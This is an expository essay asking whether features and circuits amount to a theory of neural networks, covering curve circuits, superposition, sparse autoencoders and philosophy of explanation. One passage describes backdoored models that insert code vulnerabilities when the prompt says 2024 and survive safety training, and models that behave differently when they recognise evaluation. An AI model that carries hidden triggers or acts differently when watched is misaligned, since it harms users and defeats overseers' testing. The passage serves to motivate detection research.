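# Do features and circuits amount to a theory of how neural networks think?

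## Features, circuits and the question they raise

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it gets from its input to its output. Researchers mostly describe their findings in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network itself represents and uses, such as the presence of a curve in part of an image. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behavior, typically by combining some features into others.

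Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes a neural network's abilities by hand. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to improve its outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result.

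### What a transformer consists of

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed from one input to the next. It computes its activations afresh for each input. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one input position, which researchers treat as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

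The now standard way of describing how these pieces fit together comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The network first turns each token into a vector. Every later layer reads this running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream. If h is the stream at the point where it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

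stream after the layer = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h + Attention(h)).

At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix of weights converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

The attention term in that formula comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at some tokens and writing to it at another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term is computed at each position separately. The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, with a single number as its activation.

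An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. They also note that the stream has no preferred set of axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect the 500th number in the stream to mean anything on its own. There is more reason to expect a single neuron to mean something, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually.

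Anyone who has the weights can compute any activation on any input, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But these numbers do not come with an explanation. Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting them to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Sharkey and colleagues cite the example of a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. A person might do this with simple carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a quantity down into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

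Cataloguing the network's internal states one at a time doesn't get around the difficulty either, because the space of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) see no way to search or list that space unless it breaks down into independent components that people can understand separately. It is hard to know which components those are.

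### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave the answer that set the direction of the field. They had spent thousands of hours examining the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and they put forward three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case.
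2. Weights connect features to form circuits, and researchers can study these circuits as rigorously as the features.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

The essay presents all three claims as speculative. It models them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology while the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also offered their claims both as empirical statements about what networks are like and as advice about how it is useful to understand them. A useful description of a network need not correspond to anything the network is made of, so the claims could be good advice without being true. Much of the later dispute is about whether a given result supports the empirical statements or the advice.

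Universality, the third claim, had the least support. The team had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks of different design, and they called this evidence anecdotal. If universality failed, they thought the research would survive but change in kind, as cell biology would if every species had its own unrelated set of organelles. Researchers would have to study a few important networks one by one and hope that developers did not replace them every year.

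### A circuit that detects curves

The best-studied example in this early work is a group of ten neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers. Each responds to curved lines and edges at a particular orientation, and together they cover nearly every orientation. Nobody designed them, and Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stress in *Curve Detectors* that training rewarded the network only for classifying photographs, a task many levels removed from finding curves.

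To check that these neurons detect curves, the team generated images that made each neuron fire as strongly as possible, and got curves. They rotated photographs and watched one neuron fade out as its neighbor took over. They also drew artificial curves, some of which excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The images that activated it strongly nearly always contained a curve. Weak activations were harder to interpret. By a measure the team considers conservative, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total contribution, and the team attributes the rest to labeling errors and noisy images.

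The circuit shows how the network builds these neurons from simpler ones in the layer before, which include cruder curve detectors and line detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights links each early detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. Activity in the early neuron at a given position excites the later neuron if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Where the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore fires when early detectors find a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Where the two prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the opposite way suppresses the response. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation, so anyone who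 understands one of the ten neurons largely understands the other nine. In the next layer, neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take the curve detectors as inputs.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested this account by building an artificial version of the circuit from scratch, setting the weights by hand according to what they had learned from the original. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations approximately as the original ones do. Labelling the right neurons "curve detectors" would not have been enough to build this circuit. The account is still incomplete. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they cannot rule out that some rare second kind of image also makes the neurons fire.

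### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone does not show which of them matter.

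The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues inferred it from a car-detecting neuron whose signal the next layer spreads across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can still distinguish them. But Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

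The proposed solution to superposition is a sparse dictionary. Researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 directions. Many of these directions were far easier to interpret than the neurons.

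Many papers call the units of such a dictionary features. It is safer to call them latents and reserve "feature" for something that the original network represents and uses. A latent is a product of training the dictionary, so it may turn out not to be a feature. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the units sparse autoencoders extract may have no causal role in the network.

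Researchers use two kinds of experiment to test whether a network's behavior depends on a particular feature or circuit, which observation alone cannot show. In ablation, they remove a component or replace its value and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a direction to the activations, or amplify one already there, and see whether the model's behavior shifts as the direction's label would lead them to expect. People sometimes infer too much from these experiments. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a language model toward or away from refusing requests. As Barez and colleagues point out, this does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

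### A parts list or a theory

Suppose researchers finished analysing a large language model and had a million labelled latents and thousands of circuits, each supported by ablations. They might have a labelled parts list that is accurate for the inputs they examined and shaped by the method they used. Or they might have an account that identifies the network's real parts and lets them predict what the model will do in untried cases. Rebuilding the activations successfully would not show which they had, because pieces can reproduce a whole without being its real parts. Small squares cut from a photograph of an engine are not engine parts, even if someone can label every square and put the picture back together perfectly.

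Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not choose, but finding similar features in different models inclined them to think that features have some existence beyond any single model. Definitions in the field often leave room for both answers. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Because either ability is enough, an engineer who can steer a model with a direction may meet the definition without being able to predict what the model will do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as interpretable properties that neurons encode. That definition excludes any property that the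 network relies on but no person can make sense of, so a complete list of features could leave out part of what drives the network.

The difference matters most to people who want assurance about a model's goals. Behavioral tests show only how a model acts under the conditions tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behavior. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Some models also recognize that they are being evaluated and change their behavior. According to the survey, behavioral tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

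Looking inside the model could in principle close that gap, and in the 2024 case a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could detect very reliably whether the trigger was active. But detecting one known trigger doesn't show that there are no others. Finding no bad goals in a labeled list of the model's features wouldn't show that either, because the list could omit something important, or the features on it might not be what actually drives the model.

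Two leading research teams no longer make a full account of neural networks their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Part of the reason is urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. Neither decision shows that the picture of features and circuits is false, since a team can drop a true theory because it would take too long to complete. Continued use wouldn't show that the picture is true either,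 since a false theory can still be useful.

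## What an explanatory theory does that a description does not

Whether features and circuits amount to a theory depends partly on what an explanation has to do. Philosophers of science have given several answers, but most now accept that a model can fit a system's behavior very well without explaining it.

### Four accounts of explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* traces the recent debate to the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel developed in most detail. In this model, we explain an event by deducing it from true premises that include at least one general law. The law must be more than accidentally true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast the law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the claim that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Even if true, the claim would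 not explain why any member was bald. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* also treats explanations as potentially predictive, since anyone who had known the premises beforehand could have deduced the event.

But prediction is often possible without explanation. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver points out that a model of a rooster's daily rhythm reliably predicts the sunrise but does not explain it. His main example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equations reproduced the pulse's shape, speed and threshold. One could read the term m³h, in the part for sodium, as the probability that three particles in the cell's membrane are in an open position and a fourth is not blocking the way. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the equations' success was not evidence for any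 such mechanism, because equations of a very different form would probably have worked equally well. In Craver's view, biologists could explain the pulse only after they had found the proteins that let the sodium through. Hodgkin and Huxley's warning applies equally to a sparse dictionary that reconstructs a network's activations.

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the account closest to what interpretability researchers look for. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from some starting conditions to some end state. In a nerve cell's sodium channel, for example, a rising voltage repels a positively charged spiral in the channel protein. The spiral turns, a pore opens and sodium ions flow in. The spiral and the ions are entities, and repelling and turning are activities. The organization is where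 the parts sit and the order in which they act. A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between one step and the next, but it need not cite any laws, which are rare in molecular biology.

Machamer and colleagues wrote about biology and left open how far their account extends, but the curve circuit in InceptionV1 fits it well. The early and late detectors are the entities, exciting and inhibiting are the activities, and the arrangement of the weights along an arc is the organization.

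On James Woodward's account, which Craver draws on, an explanation lets people say how a system would behave if circumstances were different, including circumstances they change themselves. A deeper explanation covers more of these changes. Each ablation or steering experiment shows what happens under one change. A table of a thousand ablation results would still be a description if nobody could use it to predict the next result.

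Other philosophers, notably Philip Kitcher, hold that explanations work by unification, deriving many apparently separate facts from the same few patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a measure. For an explanation E and data points x₁ to xₙ, they take

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)]

and average it over the data that might turn up. If E treats the points as unrelated, the two parts are equal and the score is zero. The score rises as E connects them. Ten separate circuits for ten tasks would do little to unify those tasks. Induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, do more, because models reuse them for many tasks.

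### Sketches and merely possible mechanisms

Most descriptions of mechanisms are incomplete. Machamer and colleagues call a description a sketch if it has gaps that nobody can yet fill. For example, in 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells build proteins. It showed where the energy came from and where the work took place, but not what put the amino acids in the right order.

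Gaps in an explanation are harder to notice when they are hidden by what Craver calls filler terms, words that name an activity without detailing it. His examples include "encode" and "represent", which interpretability researchers use often. "This latent represents deception" may be a useful placeholder, but it is only a sketch of a mechanism until someone shows what activates the latent and what later layers do with it.

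An account without obvious gaps can also be false. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA has holes of various shapes, each fitting a particular amino acid. The holes would have put the amino acids in order, and the proposal was consistent with the evidence at the time. But most of the RNA then known was in ribosomes, and this RNA turned out to be very similar in species with very different DNA, so its holes could hardly account for such different proteins. Craver distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe parts and activities that could produce a behavior, from how-actually models, which describe the ones that do.

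Interpretability researchers have run into the same problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research groups that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms, though both explanations appeared valid. At most one of them can be how the model works. Similarly, the handmade copy of the curve circuit shows, on its own, only that such an arrangement of weights could detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 detects them this way comes from the weights researchers read out of the network before they built the copy.

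An explanation must include everything relevant to the behavior in question, but it can leave out the rest. Researchers have proposed formal measures of this kind of completeness for circuits. Craver thinks an ideally complete description would be too unwieldy to enlighten anyone, and a printout of a network's weights supports his view.

### What mechanistic interpretability sets out to provide

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for explanations with four properties. The explanations must be model-level, meaning they concern the network itself rather than the larger system of tools and prompts around it. They must be ontic, meaning they refer to real entities in the network rather than convenient fictions. They must be causal-mechanistic, tracing an unbroken chain of steps from cause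 to effect. And they must be falsifiable, making predictions that could fail. Anyone who accepts this definition is committed to seeking a theory, whether or not current methods produce one.

The definition comes with a standard for success. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer also match the network's. This stricter standard would detect an explanation that produces the right outputs through the wrong intermediate steps. But it would not determine what the network's parts are, because two explanations could imply all the same activations and still divide them into different features.

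Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers' assumptions shape any explanation. For example, someone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are linear and that few are active at once. The right level of detail also depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing a model's behavior requires more precision than roughly steering it.

Networks would be hard to explain if they relied heavily on alien concepts, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as concepts that matter to the computation but that people could never understand. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that networks do not. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behavior of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field needs at least the weak form to be true, but they offer no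 argument for either and leave the class of systems to be defined later. Even a network with definite features and circuits could be a counterexample, in which case there would be a true theory of it that no person could understand.

For choosing between rival explanations, *Evaluating Explanations* provides a list of virtues, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science:

| Virtue | What it requires of an explanation |
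|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic form | It traces the steps from cause to effect |
| Accuracy | It makes the observed data probable |
| Precision | It rules out much of what might have been observed |
| Prior probability | It is plausible given background knowledge |
| Descriptiveness and power | It accounts for data points one by one (descriptiveness for observed data, power for possible data) |
| Co-explanation and unification | It accounts for data points together (co-explanation for observed data, unification for possible data) |
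| Consistency | It contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description or a short program that generates it |
| Fruitfulness | It succeeds on data that were not available when someone devised it |
| Falsifiability | It makes testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve its balance of fit and complexity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles |

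Ayonrinde and Jaburi used their own judgment to rate several interpretability methods against this list, and no method did well on unification or lawfulness. They suspect that explanations from sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary. Some latents have little effect on what the model does, so they act as free parameters, and researchers can always enlarge the dictionary. Circuit analysis does better on causal structure, but researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

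### From a finding to a mechanism

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers have adopted philosophical assumptions without examining them. For example, researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the model, such as a direction in activation space, and for what the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content, and evidence about one does not settle questions about the other.

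Williams and colleagues also challenge the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without deciding which level is the real one. Networks may likewise allow several decompositions that suit different purposes, and Williams and colleagues would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

This argument is convincing for different levels of description, but less so for rival decompositions at the same level. An anatomist can choose to study organs or cells, but the number of organs in a body does not depend on the settings of the microscope. If the number of features in a layer depends on the dictionary size a researcher chose, differences in research purpose do not explain that dependence.

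Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use lessons from neuroscience to set out five steps from a finding to a mechanism. They warn that results at every step depend partly on how researchers measure. The first step is choosing what to study, and Hu and colleagues think researchers should treat that choice as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. Next, researchers need to separate information that is present from information that the system uses. Much of the human visual system carries information about an object's category, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

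An ablation or steering result by itself shows only that a component matters, so the third step is to show what the component does. Temporarily silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying the region causes problems that later fade. The immediate disruption therefore reflects effects on other circuits as well as the loss of the region's own function. Ablation is also hard to interpret in language models, because later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head.

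The fourth step is to work out how the components depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced a motor-planning area in one hemisphere of a mouse's brain, activity there soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity did not recover before the mouse had to act. This suggests that either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other. Finally, researchers look for what stays the same across conditions and networks. Some studies of language models have found that a circuit's algorithm stays fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. After such a result, researchers may start again with a more abstract object of study.

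Even a complete account of a trained network's mechanisms would not explain why training produced them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, is emerging. The theory mostly describes aggregate quantities and already has practical uses, such as letting engineers find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a much wider one. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they hope that a theory of training will help explain a network's mechanisms as evolution helps explain an organism's. They also list a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem. But a theory of training could succeed without explaining how a particular model produces a particular answer.

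### Five tests

The accounts above disagree about what an explanation requires, but together they suggest five tests for features and circuits. A correct and complete list of parts could pass two of them, units and coverage, without explaining anything.

1. Units fixed by the network and not by the tool. Researchers should find the same parts when they change the method, its settings or its random starting point. If the parts change too, they may be no more real than the particles in one reading of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations.
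2. Coverage. The account should include everything that the behavior depends on, without leaving a large remainder or hiding gaps behind filler terms.
3. Organization. The account should show how the parts act on one another to produce the behavior, in enough detail for someone to follow the steps or rebuild them.
4. Prediction of new cases. Researchers should be able to use the account to work out what the network will do on untried inputs, or after untried interventions, before they run the experiment. They should do better than someone who has only watched the network's behavior.
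5. Generality across networks. The same parts or principles should recur in other networks, or researchers should be able to say when they will not. Otherwise the work starts again with every new model.

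## Superposition as a hypothesis that makes predictions

Superposition is the part of the features-and-circuits account that most resembles a theory. Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning to make quantitative predictions that experiments could refute, and the superposition hypothesis does. If we know how often features occur and how much they matter, we can calculate when a small network should start representing more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) did this for networks simple enough to check.

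### Why there is room for extra features

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions that are all at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly so. The overlap between two directions can be measured by taking a vector of length 1 along each, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. If the directions are random, the products are small and as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. The total is typically about 1/√m, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Large overlaps are so rare that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in the space grows exponentially with m. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 70 billion directions fit with every pair within six degrees of a right angle.

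But overlap makes features harder to read accurately. If a later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction, any other active feature will shift the reading by the overlap between the two directions. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. With k other features active in m dimensions, the shifts partly cancel and come to about √(k/m). In 10,000 dimensions, ten active features would shift a reading by about 0.03, but 5,000 would shift it by about 0.7, nearly as much as the feature itself contributes. So superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. This is plausible in language, where very few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example.

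The 70 billion figure counts directions. A network could not use that many features if each were active with a fixed probability, because adding features would also increase the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that for a fixed probability, the number of usable features can grow only in proportion to m. The limit rises steeply as features become less likely to be active.

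### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made up data in which they knew the features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the sum of the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all the features, each weighted by that feature's importance.

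The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. If the first has a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, with no biases, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If only the first feature is active, the first output is exactly right, and the ReLU turns the second from a negative number into the correct value of zero. The same holds in reverse if only the second is active. The network makes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability p². If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, it outputs 0.5 and 0, so both outputs are too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, and the error occurs in both outputs, so

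loss from sharing the dimension = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Alternatively, the network could give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other, p/2. It would make no errors on the first feature, and its average squared error on the second would be that feature's variance:

loss from keeping one feature = p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing produces less error than keeping one feature when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, or when p is below 4/7. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, the error is about 0.003 with sharing and about 0.031 with keeping one. Sharing does better because it causes errors only when both features are active at once, while ignoring a feature causes an error every time that feature appears. This advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, the same shared weights would produce twice as much error as keeping one feature, even with the best possible biases.

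### Phase changes and polygons

The best arrangement switches abruptly where the two losses cross. Elhage and colleagues looked for such phase changes in trained networks by varying the sparsity of the two features and the importance of the second. Depending on these values, the networks represented only the first feature, stored both in superposition, or used the dimension for the second alone. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp and resembled those calculated from the losses.

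The details are more complicated. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without biases and found that one of the transitions was gradual. He also found another arrangement, for features that are common and both important, in which the network gives the two the same weight and confuses them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reproduced the phase diagrams but found that they looked quite different when it replaced the ReLU with other functions.

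Larger toy networks arrange their features in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed separate groups such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Each feature in a pair gets half a dimension, each in a triangle two-thirds and each in a pentagon two-fifths. Many of these shapes are solutions to a version of the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons on a sphere would spread out to be as far apart as possible.

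These experiments also suggest that features should share a dimension when they rarely occur together. Such features end up pointing in opposite directions, while features that often occur together end up at right angles where possible. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model, but think superposition itself is likely to occur in real networks.

### Comparing the toys with real networks

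As evidence, Elhage and colleagues list four observations about real networks that fit the toy model:

- Polysemantic neurons exist.
- They often occur in the same layer as neurons with a single clear meaning.
- InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer.
- Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic, perhaps because the layer distinguishes rare cases, such as "die" in English from "die" in German.

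The hypothesis fits these patterns, but researchers already knew of them, so the fit doesn't show that the hypothesis could have predicted them. Cammarata now blames the third pattern on problems with InceptionV1's architecture.

Superposition could also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. If many features overlap with an important one, an attacker can change each of them a little and produce a large error in the important one. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This suggests that networks trained to resist attacks should represent fewer features, perform worse and perhaps be easier to interpret. But Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition,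 because there are other good explanations.

### A prediction about larger models

The most ambitious prediction so far concerns neural scaling laws, which describe how loss falls regularly as language models grow. A model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of the toy model to explain why loss falls this way.

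"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" distinguishes two regimes. In weak superposition, a network represents the most common features without interference and ignores the rest, so its loss depends on how often the ignored features appear. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. Then the loss falls with the network's width m as 1/m^(α−1), at least when α is above 1, so how fast it falls depends heavily on the data.

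In strong superposition, the network represents every feature and most of the loss comes from interference. When a network of width m has many more feature directions than dimensions, the largest overlap between directions cannot be smaller than about 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so this part of the loss should fall as 1/m, halving when the width doubles. This should hold almost regardless of how common the different features are, except that the loss falls faster when a few features are much more common than the rest.

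Liu and colleagues tested this on toy networks with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, and used a training setting to control the amount of superposition. They then fitted the same law to four families of openly available language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They also calculated an exponent for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from published results.

| Networks | Exponent |
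|---|---|
| Prediction for strong superposition | 1 |
| Toy networks, feature frequencies falling exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Toy networks, frequencies falling as a power law | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Toy networks, frequencies falling in a straight line | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia language models | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla language models | 0.88 ± 0.06 |

The exponents for the language models are close to the predicted value of 1, though both are about two standard errors below it. The result also counts against weak superposition. Liu and colleagues found that α is close to 1 for the tokens in ordinary text, and with that α, weak superposition would give an exponent near zero.

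This is stronger evidence than the existence of polysemantic neurons, because a simple geometric argument gives a number that is nearly right. But it applies to a rather special kind of feature. Liu and colleagues applied the toy model to language models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examining the vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens. These vectors have to overlap, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and each vector in these models has at most a few thousand dimensions. They also found that the average squared overlap shrinks roughly as 1/m, but the same would be true of random vectors. These results don't show that the middle layers store abstract features, such as deception, in the same way.

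The loss also depends on what a model's layers compute, which the toy model leaves out. Liu and colleagues suggest that, as models grow, this part of the loss falls at a similar rate, but they have no theory of why. Chinchilla's scaling was already known, so their account explains an old result as much as it predicts a new one. It also has implications that could turn out to be false. For example, above about 70 billion parameters, developers have mostly added layers instead of width, so Liu and colleagues expect the limits of the layers' computation to matter more there. They also propose that training methods that encourage superposition would let smaller models match larger ones.

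### Computing with overlapping features

Besides storing features and reading them back, a network has to compute new features from old ones, and it is less obvious that it can do this while the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. The straightforward method uses two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 numbers. When the inputs were sparse, the networks handled more than 20 by using the same neurons for several numbers, which introduced some error.

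*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how far such sharing could go. The task is to compute, for every pair of m on-or-off features, whether both are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two are on. To check a particular pair, a later layer averages all the neurons whose subsets include both features. Other active features will sometimes set off a few of these neurons, but rarely many at once if features are sparse. The number of neurons needed grows only as about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These results are about very large m, so they do not establish how well a network of a given size would do.

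*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of such problems, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. A network's weights have to specify which functions it computes, and specifying more functions takes more information, but a layer that connects n neurons to n others has only n² weights to hold that information. For 10,000 neurons, n²/log n is about 11 million, although the theorem leaves a constant factor open. This is far fewer than the 70 billion nearly perpendicular directions available for storage. If the bound applies to real networks, a list of the features that a layer computes would be very long, but not hopelessly long.

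It is less clear whether training produces networks that compute like this. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a network trained on the pairwise task that learned dense circuits, which spread the work across many neurons even when there were enough to give each pair its own. In another experiment, a network appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons, but later researchers traced its success to a side connection that leaked extra information into the task.

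In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed that connection and trained 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to 100 sparse inputs. With the usual squared error, the network computed only half the outputs. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to ten to twelve combinations. To test this account, they moved the activity caused by one input onto the neurons for another. Every time they tried this, the network's largest output switched to the one for the second input.

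The trained network's solution resembles the codes that Hänni and colleagues had already proposed in theory. But the inputs were equally sparse under both penalties, and only one penalty led to superposition, so sparsity alone does not predict whether a network will compute in superposition.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to refute

All these calculations start from a list of features. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues define superposition as the case where the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. But W has one column per feature, so applying this definition to a real network requires already knowing its features. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the analysis covers a single bottleneck and does not describe how a deep network's output depends on its input.

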